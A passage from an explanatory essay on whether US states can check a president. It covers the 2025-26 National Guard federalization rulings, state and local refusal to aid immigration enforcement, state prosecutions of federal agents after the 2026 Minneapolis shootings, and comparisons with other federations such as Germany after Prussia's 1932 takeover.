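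The ruling also changed what deference to the president means in practice. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed the deployment to continue under its lenient "honest judgment" test. In 2026 the court applied the same test to the alleged rebellion and ruled against the president. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026) reprints a press release from Governor Gavin Newsom's office that quotes the holding and celebrates the decision.

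Some judges wanted to go further. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider its first ruling in the Los Angeles case, over a dissent by Judge Ronald Gould. In December another judge urged the larger panel in the Portland case to rethink how far courts should defer when a state objects (Ninth Circuit, 2025). The judge's statement relies on the clause of the Constitution that requires the federal government to protect states from domestic violence when they ask for help. The framers debated that clause together with the militia power, which suggests that a state's wishes should carry some weight. If courts accepted this, a governor's objection, which now has almost no legal effect, would become a reason for closer review.

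Both *Trump v. Illinois* and the 2026 ruling were preliminary decisions about what was probably lawful while the cases continued, and neither was an Insurrection Act case. Just Security argues that the Supreme Court's order would still make that act harder to use, because the administration claimed in the Guard cases that protecting federal agents is not executing the law, and the act's broader provisions are about executing the law. The Justice Department's position goes back to a Nixon-era opinion, so abandoning it would be awkward. This is a good argument to make in court, but it would not restrain a president who ignored court rulings.

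### The administration's case

Federal agents in Los Angeles faced violence. In its first ruling, the Ninth Circuit cited undisputed evidence that protesters had "pinned down" several federal officers and thrown concrete chunks and bottles at them. After *Trump v. Illinois*, the White House said the president had promised voters he would enforce immigration law and had sent the Guard to protect the officers doing it. Justice Alito thought the duty to protect those officers was enough to justify the troops.

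The conservative commentator Hans von Spakovsky (2025), in *National Guard Decision Is a Win for Public Safety*, blamed Newsom for ignoring the "mayhem" and called the deployment a gain for residents and local police as well as federal agents. The serious constitutional point behind this is that immigration law is federal, and a governor who dislikes it could make it unenforceable by leaving federal officers to face crowds alone. The government's lawyers argued to Breyer that Newsom had no more of a veto over the president than Governor Faubus had at Little Rock.

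The administration also presented the deployments in Washington and Memphis as a response to crime. Memphis had one of the highest violent crime rates in the country, but crime was falling in both cities before the troops came.

This case was strongest in the first days in Los Angeles and weakened as the deployments went on. Mayor Karen Bass ended the downtown curfew after a week, yet the president kept some guardsmen under his command until the end of the year. In Chicago, Perry found that the Department of Homeland Security's accounts of events were "simply unreliable". The comparison with Faubus is also flawed, because he was defying a court order and Newsom was seeking one.

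### Governors followed their parties

The three governors whose Guards the president federalized were Democrats, and all three states sued. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said the administration had told him to call up his Guard or lose command of it, and he refused. Republican governors supplied the troops for Memphis and New Orleans and most of the reinforcements in Washington. Greg Abbott of Texas publicly approved the use of Texas soldiers in Illinois, though federalization did not require his consent.

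Abbott's decision is stronger evidence against the theory of joint resistance than anything in the laboratory games. In Cason and Mui's experiment, a responder rewarded by the leader could help the victim or stay quiet, but could not join the attack. American governors can help a president act against another state, because their soldiers can serve there.

A few Republican governors opposed some of the deployments. Phil Scott of Vermont turned down a request to send guardsmen to Washington, and Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma criticized the sending of Texas soldiers into Illinois over its governor's objections. Neither hindered the president much, since other states could supply soldiers. Nobody knows how many Republican governors would have objected if the president had taken control of their own Guards without their consent, because in Republican states he chose only cities where the governor was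 willing.

Judges followed party less closely. Trump had appointed Immergut and two of the three judges who unanimously let him keep the troops in Los Angeles; Biden had appointed the third. Republican presidents had appointed three of the six justices who ruled against Trump in December, and two of those three were his own appointees. That makes the rulings against him harder for his supporters to dismiss.

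The states' power to refuse did not help cities whose governors agreed with the president. Memphis's mayor opposed the deployment there, but a mayor has no authority over the Guard. The county's commissioners voted down both a resolution supporting the deployment and one asking the governor to oppose it.

### Guard units for civil disturbances

While lawyers argued over deployments, the administration changed how every state's Guard prepares for protests. In August 2025 the National Guard Bureau told each state to set up a "quick reaction force" for civil disturbances. Humpal (2026), in *Command Responsibility at Home*, explains that the directive set common deadlines, courses and equipment without needing a new law. Humpal, an Air Force officer who teaches at the Air Force Academy, was writing in a personal capacity.

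There are good reasons for such units. In Minneapolis in 2020, state and local leaders gave the Guard conflicting instructions, which slowed its response and put soldiers and civilians at greater risk. A unit that already has trained leaders, radios and shields should do better. A governor could also use such a unit to protect a lawful march, as in the opening case.

The same preparation makes the unit more useful to a president, who can federalize it along with its equipment. Critics of the plan fear that it will produce a national force for suppressing unrest. Humpal worries instead that, because soldiers tend to become good at what they practice, a federal definition of readiness could gradually make crowd control a main purpose of the Guard without any governor having chosen it.

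Humpal wants governors to set their own written priorities for the Guard, such as fighting wildfires and responding to cyberattacks, and to allow crowd control only under stated conditions. Neighboring states could agree that their guardsmen will not police each other's protests unless both governors consent in writing. These measures would bind the Guard only while governors command it, but a unit that has spent years on wildfires would still be slower to convert to riot control if a president took it over.

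### What restrained the president?

State forces did almost nothing to restrain the president. No Guard unit is on record as refusing federalization, and California's adjutant general passed on the president's order the same evening. No governor sent police or soldiers to block federalized troops. The governors who objected went to court, and the troops left after the governors won.

The administration mostly obeyed the rulings against it, though sometimes grudgingly. In Oregon it obeyed the first order by keeping the state's guardsmen away, but tried to send California guardsmen instead. In Illinois it kept the troops off the streets for 75 days while it waited for the Supreme Court to rule. On December 31, 2025, the president announced that he would withdraw the Guard from all three cities, but promised to "come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form". Later that day an appeals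 court ordered him to return control of the California Guard to Newsom, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump must relinquish California National Guard to Newsom, appeals court rules*.

Court orders are a safeguard that depends on cooperation. Judges Breyer and Perry had no soldiers, and their orders worked because the president, the defense secretary and the generals below them complied. The disputes therefore show that a state can defeat a president who accepts the authority of the courts. They provide very little evidence about a president who does not accept it, which is the case a self-enforcing safeguard has to handle.

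The states still provided government plaintiffs that the president did not control, which a country with a single government would have lacked. California sued two days after the first order, through an attorney general whom the president could not fire or instruct. Even full control of the Justice Department would not let a president prevent such lawsuits. Private citizens might have sued too, but they would have had more trouble proving an injury than a governor who had lost command of several thousand soldiers.

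Having their own police also helped the states win. Immergut pointed to the work of civilian police in Portland, and Breyer found local officers fully able to handle protests in Los Angeles. Illinois told the Supreme Court that its own police had dealt with the isolated trouble there. A state that can keep order makes it harder for a president to claim that only soldiers can, and it does so without confronting federal agents, but this advantage also depends on someone in Washington caring whether the claim is true.

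There is one hint that the prospect of state resistance directly affected federal decisions. When the administration had to explain to the Supreme Court why it preferred the Guard to the regular Army in Illinois, one reason it gave was that regular soldiers might provoke "even more strident resistance" from state leaders and get even less help from local police, according to a passage reproduced by Just Security. Lawyers wrote this to win a particular argument, so it may not reflect the president's thinking. If it does, governors had some influence over which force he sent, even though they could not stop him from sending one.

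It is less clear why the president obeyed the courts. He may have expected his own officers to resist an order that a court had forbidden. If so, the check depended on the same people whom the opening case assumes will obey. Or the deployments may not have mattered enough to him to justify a constitutional crisis. He could send immigration agents to other cities without the Guard, and the administration moved many of them from Chicago to Charlotte and New Orleans while the case was pending. A president trying to stay in office after losing an election would have far more to gain from disobeying.

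Speed also matters in that situation. Perry stopped the Chicago deployment within days, but in Los Angeles the appeals court's deference let the president keep the Guard there for six months. A president who needed soldiers in a city only for the week of an election or a contested count could get what he wanted even if he lost every lawsuit. Newsom's office called the October 2026 ruling a critical safeguard for the following month's elections. The ruling should at least make the next case faster, because a district judge in the western states can now cite it on the first day.

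The administration came closest to open defiance in June 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that he didn't "believe district courts should be setting national security policy" and suggested that he might not obey Breyer's ruling, according to San Jose Inside's *Appeals Court Lets Trump Keep Control of California National Guard in L.A.* The Ninth Circuit suspended the ruling before his willingness to obey it was tested. If it had not, and Hegseth had kept the troops in Los Angeles anyway, Newsom would have had a judgment in his favor, the police, and a Guard missing 4,000 soldiers.

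## What can state and local police refuse to do?

If the president takes control of a state's National Guard, the governor still has the police. They could not fight federal troops, but a president who wants to arrest people in large numbers usually needs their help. They can lawfully refuse under the Constitution's anti-commandeering rule, which bars the national government from ordering state officials to carry out federal programs. Refusing takes almost no force, since a sheriff who will not hold prisoners for federal agents can release them on the usual date, and a president who objects has to send someone to collect them.

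### Why immigration agents need local jails

Immigration enforcement is a federal job, but federal officers are too few to do much of it alone. The Department of Homeland Security announced in January 2026 that ICE had hired 12,000 officers and agents in under a year, bringing its total to 22,000. The table compares federal forces with the FBI's count of 751,989 state and local officers in October 2025.

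| Federal force | Officers | State and local officers for each federal one |
|---|---|---|
| ICE, fiscal 2023 | 12,318 | 61 |
| ICE, January 2026 | 22,000 | 34 |
| ICE and Customs and Border Protection, fiscal 2023 | 58,365 | 13 |
| All federal police, fiscal 2023 | 133,798 | 6 |

Local officers also meet far more people than federal officers do, through traffic stops, emergency calls and bar fights. When they arrest someone, the jail takes fingerprints, which go to the FBI and from there to Homeland Security. If the prints match an immigration record, ICE can send a detainer, a request to hold the person for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise be released. If the jail agrees, an ICE officer can collect someone who is already identified, unarmed and in custody. If it declines, ICE has to find the person at home or at work, and usually sends a team to do so.

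Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jail pickup takes two officers two hours and a street arrest takes six officers eight hours. A thousand arrests, half of each kind, then take 26,000 officer-hours. If every jail stops cooperating, all thousand must be street arrests, which take 48,000 officer-hours, so an agency with a fixed staff would make 46 percent fewer arrests.

The administration seems to reason the same way. When Tom Homan, the White House's border adviser, withdrew 700 officers from Minnesota in February 2026, he said that more counties were letting agents collect people from jails, so he needed fewer officers on the streets.

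That operation, Operation Metro Surge, had brought more than 4,000 federal agents to Minnesota, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Community impacts from Operation Metro Surge*. Minnesota has about 5.8 million people, so matching that density nationwide would take roughly 234,000 agents. That is more than three times the combined strength of ICE and Customs and Border Protection, even after the hiring, so a president can deploy agents at that density in a few states at once but not in all fifty.

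This does little to protect a state where the president chooses to concentrate federal agents. The agents sent to Minnesota outnumbered Minneapolis's roughly 600 police officers by more than six to one.

Refusal is also a weak check when the president wants to arrest only a few particular people. In the opening case, federal officers might need to arrest only forty protest organizers. They could do that without local help and hold all forty in one federal prison.

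### The anti-commandeering rule

The rule's roots lie in the disputes over slavery. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that punished people for carrying off alleged fugitives. But Justice Story, who had also written *Martin v. Mott*, added that the national government could not make states help enforce the federal fugitive law. A state could stand aside but could not get in the way. Wisconsin's highest court went further in 1854 by freeing a man in federal custody for helping a fugitive escape. It even refused to send the Supreme Court a record of the decision, according to The New Republic's *How Extreme Can Democratic Governors Get to Stop Trump?*

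The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress could not conscript state officers, even temporarily and for a modest task. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the national government's power would grow enormously if it could use the police of all fifty states for free.

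Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that the rule might make tyranny more likely, because a national government that could not use state officials would build a larger bureaucracy of its own. ICE's growth since 2025 fits that warning, though the federal government would probably have expanded the agency anyway.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), New Jersey wanted to legalize sports betting, but a federal law barred states from doing so. Defenders of the law argued that it only stopped states from acting and did not order them to act. The Court called this distinction empty, since Congress was giving orders to a state legislature either way. Justice Alito gave three reasons for the anti-commandeering rule: it divides power, it lets voters see which government to blame, and it makes Congress pay for its own programs.

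*Murphy* matters to police because another federal statute, section 1373, forbids local governments to stop their staff from sharing people's immigration status with federal authorities. Several federal courts have since held the statute unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Under the limit from *Prigg*, which still applies, a governor can order troopers not to join a raid but cannot order them to block the road to it. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of a California law that restricts cooperation with immigration agents, reasoning that a state does not obstruct federal officers merely by declining to help them, even if that makes their work harder.

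States have a weaker legal case when they regulate federal agents directly, especially if the rules treat those agents worse than the state's own officers. California banned most face coverings for federal agents in 2025. A federal judge blocked the ban in February 2026 because it exempted the state police.

### How Washington gets around a refusal

The simplest way around an unwilling governor is to find willing local officers. Section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets ICE train and deputize them. Some of these agreements cover only people in jail, while others, which the administration revived in 2025, let officers enforce immigration law on patrol. By the Department of Homeland Security's count, agreements rose from 135 in January 2025 to more than 1,000 that September, and they passed 1,200 by the end of the year. If 1,200 agencies each assigned ten officers, the combined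 12,000 would nearly equal ICE's whole force of 2023.

The anti-commandeering rule restricts the federal government, not the states, so it does not protect a sheriff whose state requires cooperation with federal agents. Florida and Texas have passed laws requiring sheriffs to sign immigration enforcement agreements with the federal government. Illinois bans such agreements, and a New York legislator told The New Republic in 2025 that she was discussing a ban with the governor's office.

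Federal money gives Washington influence even where no local officer volunteers. Federal grants to state and local governments totaled about $1.1 trillion in fiscal 2024. Under Supreme Court precedent, Congress must state grant conditions clearly and relate them to the grant's purpose, and it may not threaten to withhold so much money that a state has no real choice. Judges in both of Trump's terms have ruled that he cannot withhold funds from places simply because they don't cooperate on immigration, The New Republic reports. The threats continue, and Just Security recounts one to cut off all federal funds to California's two public university systems. A state that wins such a case after a year may already have closed a laboratory or laid off staff.

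States find it harder to withhold data in shared databases, because they built those databases for other purposes. Homeland Security has received fingerprints from all 3,181 local jurisdictions since 2013, and a sheriff who stopped sending prints would lose the FBI's criminal background checks. Washington relies on states to help run Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and in 2025 it gave ICE access to the records of some 79 million people enrolled. Many states sued, and in December a judge limited what ICE could take from those states to basic details such as names and addresses.

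Finally, the president can reduce the need for local help by enlarging the federal agencies. A July 2025 law gave ICE about $75 billion over four years, including $45 billion for detention, which can pay for space to replace cells that counties may refuse to rent out. This expansion is probably the most serious long-term threat to refusal as a check, since it doesn't require any state's consent. But ICE, with 22,000 officers, is still far from being able to do without local jails.

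Federal prosecutors can also treat refusal as a crime. The Justice Department served grand jury subpoenas on Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, its attorney general, Keith Ellison, and other state and local leaders. The conduct it cited included guidance from two counties on how staff should deal with ICE agents on county property, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Court quashes DOJ’s retaliatory subpoena of AG Ellison’s Office* (2026). A federal judge threw out the subpoenas in June 2026 as an effort to "harass and retaliate against them", the Associated Press' *Federal judge halts Trump administration effort to subpoena Walz* (2026) reports. The ruling protected these officials, but a county clerk elsewhere might still hand over a file to avoid hiring a lawyer.

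### Can a state prosecute a federal officer?

Federal agents can still hurt people when state and local police refuse to help them. A state can respond by charging the agents with crimes under its own law. The main obstacle is Supremacy Clause immunity, which comes from the part of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme.

The leading case is *In re Neagle* (1890). David Neagle, a deputy marshal, was guarding Justice Stephen Field of the Supreme Court when a former California judge with a grudge attacked Field at a railway station. Neagle shot the attacker dead, and California charged Neagle with murder. The Supreme Court freed him, though no statute had specifically provided for bodyguards. Presidents now claim a "protective power" to use troops, based partly on the same decision.

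Under *Neagle*, an officer is immune if federal law authorized the act and the officer did no more than was necessary and proper. *Delivering accountability for federal agents who violated state law*, an opinion article in the Minneapolis Times, points out that the second condition depends on details such as video, training and the day's instructions. An agent in the opening case would have trouble showing that federal law authorized the act, since a judge had already ruled the order unlawful.

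Godar (2025), in *Can States Prosecute Federal Officials?*, traces state prosecutions of federal officials back to the War of 1812, when New England states charged customs officers who enforced an unpopular trade embargo. Prosecutions aimed at blocking federal policy have generally failed. Mississippi charged the chief marshal with disorderly conduct for ordering tear gas during the riot at Oxford. A federal judge dismissed the charge because the marshal had reasonably believed drastic action was necessary. Wyoming charged federal wildlife officers with trespass and littering after they collared wolves on private land, and an appeals court dismissed the case as an attempt to hinder a locally unpopular program.

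States have had more success prosecuting federal officers when the officer's use of force looked unreasonable. During Prohibition, judges let some cases continue against officers who had fired into cars they suspected of carrying alcohol. But in 1926 a judge freed a customs officer who had killed the driver of a smuggler's car as it fled, after finding the force justified.

Newly elected officials may drop a state's case against a federal officer, even a promising one. In 1992 an FBI sniper at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, accidentally killed Vicki Weaver, the unarmed wife of a separatist under siege. Idaho charged the sniper with involuntary manslaughter after federal prosecutors declined to act. A divided appeals court tentatively let the case go ahead in 2001, but a newly elected county prosecutor dropped it a week later. In Virginia, a judge dismissed the state's prosecution of two U.S. Park Police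 officers over a killing in 2017, and a newly elected attorney general abandoned the appeal.

### Minneapolis, 2026

On January 7, 2026, ICE agent Jonathan Ross shot and killed Renee Good, an American citizen, in her car in Minneapolis. The FBI and the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension (BCA), which investigates for the state, agreed that day to work together. BCA agents were waiting at a federal building to join the interviews when they learned that the agreement had been canceled, according to a timeline in *Hennepin County Attorney’s Office, State of Minnesota, Bureau of Criminal Apprehension sue* (2026). By evening the U.S. attorney had confirmed that federal officials would share no evidence. The county attorney's office, which published the timeline and prosecutes felonies in Minneapolis, is a party to the dispute, but its dates match other reports.

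Several senior federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned six days after the shooting, partly over this decision. The Marshall Project (2026) quotes a former county prosecutor who called the shut-out "beyond anything I’ve ever encountered". Many checks depend on this kind of refusal inside the national executive, but the resignations did not get the state its evidence.

On January 14 another ICE agent, Christian Castro, shot Julio Sosa-Celis, a Venezuelan man, in the leg. FBI and BCA agents again started working together, and federal officials again ended the cooperation. The Justice Department charged Sosa-Celis with attacking the agent but moved to drop the case in February, citing new evidence. The next day ICE's acting director said two agents had lied under oath about the incident.

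On January 24, Border Patrol agent Jesus Ochoa and customs officer Raymundo Gutierrez shot and killed Alex Pretti, according to MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti*. Pretti was also an American citizen. Federal agents physically kept the BCA away from the scene, a public street, and the FBI's local chief told it that he was under orders to do so. The BCA got a warrant the same day, but the federal officers had already left without securing the scene. State investigators soon had to leave too because protesters and federal officers were facing off nearby, according to Sahan Journal.

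This was the closest the two governments came to the confrontation in the opening case. State officers had authority to investigate a killing, but armed federal officers had orders to keep them out, so the state officers went to a judge instead of forcing their way in. That was surely wise, since a gunfight between police forces would have been far worse than a spoiled crime scene, but it let the federal officers who controlled the street decide what happened to the evidence.

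*Agonistic Federalism* recounts that federal officials publicly called Good and Pretti domestic terrorists, and that an FBI official who tried to investigate Good's death was forced out. In March, ICE formally refused to release any evidence in the Good case. The county, the state and the BCA then sued the Justice Department and Homeland Security in Washington.

The federal government gave way on July 13, after more than six months. It handed over hard drives, Good's car and other physical evidence under an agreement that also gave federal prosecutors the BCA's files, according to *Hennepin County Attorney’s Office announces two-way evidence sharing* (2026). KAXE (2026) reports that the material included body-camera footage and officers' statements.

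By then the county had charged two agents without the federal files. It charged Gregory Morgan Jr. with felony assault over an encounter on Highway 62 in February, in which he drew his gun. He testified that he feared an ambush and wanted people to back off (Blume, 2026, *ICE agent breaks down in court over Operation Metro Surge*). In May the county charged Castro, alleging that he stood alone in the yard of a house and fired through its front door, and that the bullet ended up in the wall of a child's room. Withholding evidence therefore delays a state prosecution but does not always prevent it, though Castro's case was unusually easy to bring once his own agency had said he lied.

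| Incident | State or county case | Federal response | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renee Good, killed January 7 | Under investigation | Withheld evidence until July | No charges announced by mid-November; family suing |
| Julio Sosa-Celis, wounded January 14 | Castro charged with four counts of assault and one of falsely reporting a crime | Charged Castro in September with lying to investigators | Castro has pleaded not guilty to the federal charge |
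| Alex Pretti, killed January 24 | Under investigation | Blocked the scene; withheld evidence until July | No charges announced by mid-November |
| Highway 62, February | Morgan charged with felony assault | No federal charge reported | Morgan's lawyers want a federal trial |

The county says it has not prejudged either killing. Its investigations were "far from over" in October (Blume, 2026, *Minneapolis ICE shootings*). Good's family filed two civil lawsuits that month (Wild and Riess, 2026, *Family of Renee Good sues US government and Trump officials*). Pretti's parents were still asking federal authorities for evidence at the end of October (Keller and Thompson, 2026, *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence*).

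Castro's federal case suggests that the national executive will sometimes prosecute its own agents. The Associated Press' *ICE officer pleads not guilty to lying about shooting* (2026) reports that the Justice Department alleges he falsely reported an attack with a shovel and a broom. But the president could pardon him for that crime, though not for the assaults that the county has charged.

### What a state prosecution can withstand

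Federal officers usually ask to move a state case to federal court. District Judge Nancy Brasel heard two days of evidence on Morgan's request in October, according to Blume (2026), *ICE agent's legal fate now rests with judge after emotional testimony*, and his lawyers were still seeking a federal trial in mid-November, Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *ICE agent trial*. If the case moved, county lawyers would still prosecute it under Minnesota law, and the president still could not pardon a conviction, as the Hennepin County Attorney's Office explains in *Hennepin County Attorney's Office charges ICE agent in shooting of Julio Sosa-Celis* (2026). But a federal judge would decide whether the agent is immune.

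State prosecution of federal agents comes closer to a self-enforcing safeguard than anything the states did with their Guards in 2025. The president cannot fire the state prosecutor, drop the charge or pardon the convict. Minnesota also sets no time limit on charging someone for a killing, so a president who hides evidence must rely on every later president to hide it too. A 30-year-old agent could be charged decades from now, and may consider that before obeying an unlawful order, even if the current president has promised protection.

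The prosecution still depends on someone bringing the agent to court. If a president moved an accused agent to another state and ordered federal officers to prevent the arrest, Minnesota would need that state's governor to hand the agent over, and a governor from the president's party might refuse. A federal judge could also release an agent jailed by the state, as judges did with many of the marshals northern states arrested in the 1850s. That power is proper when a state is harassing officers for doing their jobs, but it means that federal courts make the final decision on whether the state can hold an agent.

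Hennepin County's voters also influence these cases because they elect the county attorney. Mary Moriarty, the county attorney who brought the charges, presented the last budget of her term in October 2026, according to the Hennepin County Attorney's Office. Her successor will take over Castro's and Morgan's cases and, unless Moriarty acts first, the decision about Ross, Ochoa and Gutierrez. A new prosecutor can greatly change the course of a case, as happened in Idaho and Virginia.

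Other counties can prepare for such cases before anyone is hurt. According to MN Crime's *Ramsey County Expands Oversight of Federal Agents*, Ramsey County, which includes St. Paul, now requires its police agencies to take a report and assign a case number whenever someone accuses a federal agent of a felony. Evidence from bystanders matters more when the national government controls the other evidence. Moriarty's office opened a website where the public could send photos and videos, and was already examining 17 incidents at the time, according to The Center Square.

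It is unclear how much any of this contributed to the end of the operation, which the administration announced on February 12. Ellison credited the people of Minnesota in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *‘The people of Minnesota ended the surge’* (2026), but he had opposed the operation and was claiming a victory. National anger over two deaths captured on video would be enough to explain the withdrawal. Homan's remarks about jails even suggest that cooperation by some counties made it easier to send agents home.

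### Would the police follow the governor?

Elected sheriffs run most of the jails that ICE relies on, and a governor usually cannot dismiss them. A state can pass a law that binds them. Minnesota's attorney general advised in 2025 that state law forbids jails from holding people on immigration detainers past their release dates. But a sheriff may ignore such a law for months while the state sues.

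Sheriffs have defied governors as readily as presidents. Richard Mack, one of the two sheriffs who won *Printz*, later founded an association of "constitutional sheriffs" who claim they may refuse to enforce laws they think unconstitutional. In 2023 most of the sheriffs in Illinois said they would not enforce the state's new ban on assault weapons. A Democratic governor who praises local officers for defying the federal government may find officers in another county defying the state.

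Many officers also like the president. The Fraternal Order of Police, the country's largest police organization, endorsed Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Officers who support him may still obey a governor who opposes him, since the guardsmen of 1957 and 1962 show that people often obey orders they dislike. But police work gives officers many chances to help federal agents quietly. The New Republic describes local officers running license plate searches for immigration agents, or passing on information in informal group chats, despite rules against it. A search takes seconds, and nobody may notice unless the department checks its logs.

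Joining a federal task force can change an officer's loyalties and legal position. In *Texas v. Kleinert* (2017), a federal appeals court held that an Austin police detective who had killed a man while serving on an FBI task force was immune from state prosecution because he had been acting as a federal officer. Any local officer whom ICE deputizes might raise the same defense.

Governors know that their control over state police is uncertain. In 2025 The New Republic asked 11 Democratic governors' offices about plans to restrict unlawful federal operations, and only two gave concrete answers, mostly about lawsuits. The magazine also asked what would happen if state police demanded a warrant and federal officers drew their weapons. A trooper who obeyed the governor in that situation would risk being shot or indicted on federal charges.

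Police can obey an order to stay away from a raid much more easily than an order to block one. A trooper only has to patrol as usual, and one who sides with the president would have to break a rule to help. A governor with a divided police force can therefore probably close the state's jails to federal agents and keep its patrols out of raids, but should not count on the same officers to physically block the agents.

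## How do other democratic federations divide soldiers and police?

The United States is unusual among democratic federations because its states have their own soldiers. Germany, India, Canada, Australia and Switzerland also leave most policing to their regions, but none of them now lets a region keep its own army units.

| Country | Who commands soldiers | Who commands most police | Emergency power of the center | Last use |
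|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Defense minister; the chancellor in wartime | 16 state governments | Compel a state to obey federal law, or take command of its police | Never, since 1949 |
| India | National cabinet | State governments | Suspend a state's government | Manipur, 2025 |
| Canada | National cabinet | Provinces and cities, though most provinces hire the federal police | Temporary special powers, which leave police under their usual commanders | February 2022 |
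| Australia | Defense minister | State governments | Send troops; no power to suspend a state's government | No takeover; best-known use of troops in 1978 |
| Switzerland | Federal Council, the national cabinet | 26 cantons | Intervene where a canton cannot keep order | Ticino, 1890, under a federal commissioner |

India's states come closest to having their own soldiers, with battalions of armed police who live in barracks and carry rifles. Swiss cantons had their own infantry until army reforms in the 2000s. Brazil's state military police are closer to the American model. In all five countries, a region that wanted to resist would have to rely on its police. A president would struggle to take over American police, but in 1932 a German chancellor took just an afternoon to seize control of the country's largest police force.

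### Prussia, July 1932

Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's people and territory. A coalition led by the Social Democrats had governed it since 1920. Prussia's interior minister, Carl Severing, commanded 90,000 police, while the national army had 100,000 men. That is 0.9 police officers per soldier, close to the American ratio of 0.84 armed people outside the president's command for each one under it.

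The coalition lost its majority in April 1932. The Nazis and Communists won a combined 219 of the 423 seats in the state parliament but would not govern together, so the old ministers stayed on as caretakers. Several other states, including Bavaria and Saxony, had caretaker governments too, and the national government left those alone.

The chancellor, Franz von Papen, was a conservative who wanted an authoritarian state and saw Prussia's government as an obstacle. In June his government lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, and street fighting spread. On July 17 a Nazi march through Altona, a Prussian city beside Hamburg, set off a battle that killed 18 people. Papen said Prussia could no longer keep order, but President Paul von Hindenburg had already signed a decree on July 14 making Papen commissioner for Prussia, and had left it undated so that Papen could choose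 when to use it.

On July 20 Papen called in the Prussian ministers and dismissed them. Severing replied that he would "yield only to force". A second decree gave the defense minister executive power in Berlin and the surrounding province, put the uniformed police there under military command, and made disobedience punishable by prison or a fine. That afternoon a police chief whom Papen had just appointed came to Severing's office with two officers, and Severing left with them. According to *COUP D'ETAT*, a newspaper report from that month, he surrendered when Papen's deputy threatened to arrest him. Soldiers occupied the Berlin police headquarters and detained its three most senior men, who went home the next day after promising in writing to do no more official work.

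### Why the ministers did not resist

The Social Democrats' national leaders had decided four days earlier not to use force, because they feared a civil war and had good reason to expect to lose it. The army had artillery, and nobody was sure that the police would fight it. That spring, the Social Democrats had also helped reelect the president who signed the decrees. A Social Democratic president had used the same emergency power in 1923 to remove left-wing governments in Saxony and Thuringia, so the party could hardly call the power illegitimate.

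In 1920 a general strike defeated a right-wing coup, but by 1932 more than five million people were out of work and employers could easily have replaced strikers. The Communists, the other large workers' party, were bitter rivals of the Social Democrats. *The Weimar Republic*, a chronology of the period, attributes the lack of a revolt to this division and to the army's determination to crush one. The ministers had also just lost an election, and a national election was eleven days away. A lawsuit and an election campaign must have seemed safer ways to fight back.

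Otto Klepper, Prussia's finance minister, thought he and his fellow ministers had given up too soon. Writing from exile a year later, he recalled that Papen and his interior minister had seemed very uncertain at the meeting. Klepper suggested an hour's recess to plan a response, but Severing said there was nothing to discuss. By Klepper's account, Papen's side ordered the army to move only after that. Klepper had reason to blame a colleague, and Papen might still have won because he had the army. But if the account is right, Papen learned that he would face no resistance before he had to commit any soldiers.

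The choice of target also fits the laboratory games in which a leader attacks one player and spares the other. Bavaria and Baden joined Prussia's lawsuit because a chancellor could use the same power against them, but neither sent police to help.

### What the court in Leipzig decided

Prussia sued the next day in the State Court in Leipzig. On July 25 the court refused to suspend the decree while it considered the case, and it did not rule until October 25.

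Article 48 of the constitution gave the president two powers. He could use the army to compel a state that had failed in its duties, and he could take "necessary" measures where public order was in serious danger. The court found that Prussia had not failed in its duties. But it accepted that order was in danger, so the president could temporarily transfer the ministers' powers to a commissioner. He could not remove the ministers from office or stop them from representing Prussia in the Reichsrat, the national chamber of the states.

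The ruling gave each side something, but it left Papen in control of the police. The Prussian cabinet kept its titles and met every week, while his commissioners ran the ministries. In the 97 days between the takeover and the ruling, the commissioners had replaced many senior officials and police commanders, and they did not intend to give power back.

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and his ally Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry. Within weeks Göring enrolled about 50,000 members of the SA and other nationalist paramilitaries as auxiliary police. In March Hitler's government sent commissioners to take over the police in the states it did not yet control, including Bavaria. Bavaria's premier asked the local army commander for help but got none.

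Papen's takeover did not make Hitler chancellor, but it meant that a national commissioner already controlled Prussia's police by January 1933. Göring had only to take the commissioner's place. A democratic Prussian government could at least have tried to use the police to stop Hitler, though it might have failed.

### The Basic Law's rules on force

The Allies abolished Prussia in 1947, and West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, left policing to the states. The largest state today, North Rhine-Westphalia, has about 18 million of the country's 84 million people. The national government has a Federal Police for borders, railways and airports, and it may use soldiers at home only where the Basic Law expressly allows it.

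| Article | What the national government may do | When | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Tell states to lend police to each other, and send Federal Police or soldiers to support them | A disaster endangers more than one state | The Bundesrat can end it |
| 37 | Take "the necessary steps" to make a state obey | A state breaks its duties under federal law | The Bundesrat must consent first |
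| 87a | Use soldiers to protect civilian property and fight organized armed insurgents | A grave threat to the state or the constitutional order is too much for the police | The Bundestag or the Bundesrat can end it |
| 91 | Take command of the police of that state and of others | A state will not or cannot fight such a threat | The Bundesrat can end it |

The Bundestag is the elected lower house of parliament, and the Bundesrat is made up of delegates from the state governments. A state may also ask for help. States often borrow police from one another. The broadcaster DW reported that other states sent 1,800 officers to Saxony-Anhalt for its election weekend in September 2026.

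Germany strictly limits the use of soldiers at home. According to the German military's summary, *Article 87 a (4) of the Basic Law*, the threatened state must be unable or unwilling to deal with the danger, and state and federal police together must not be enough. Soldiers may then support the police but not replace them. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed the army to use military weapons in a disaster of catastrophic proportions under Article 35, but added that danger from a crowd of demonstrators does not count as such a disaster. For using troops at a protest, the Basic Law has nothing as permissive as the obstruction trigger in the US Insurrection Act.

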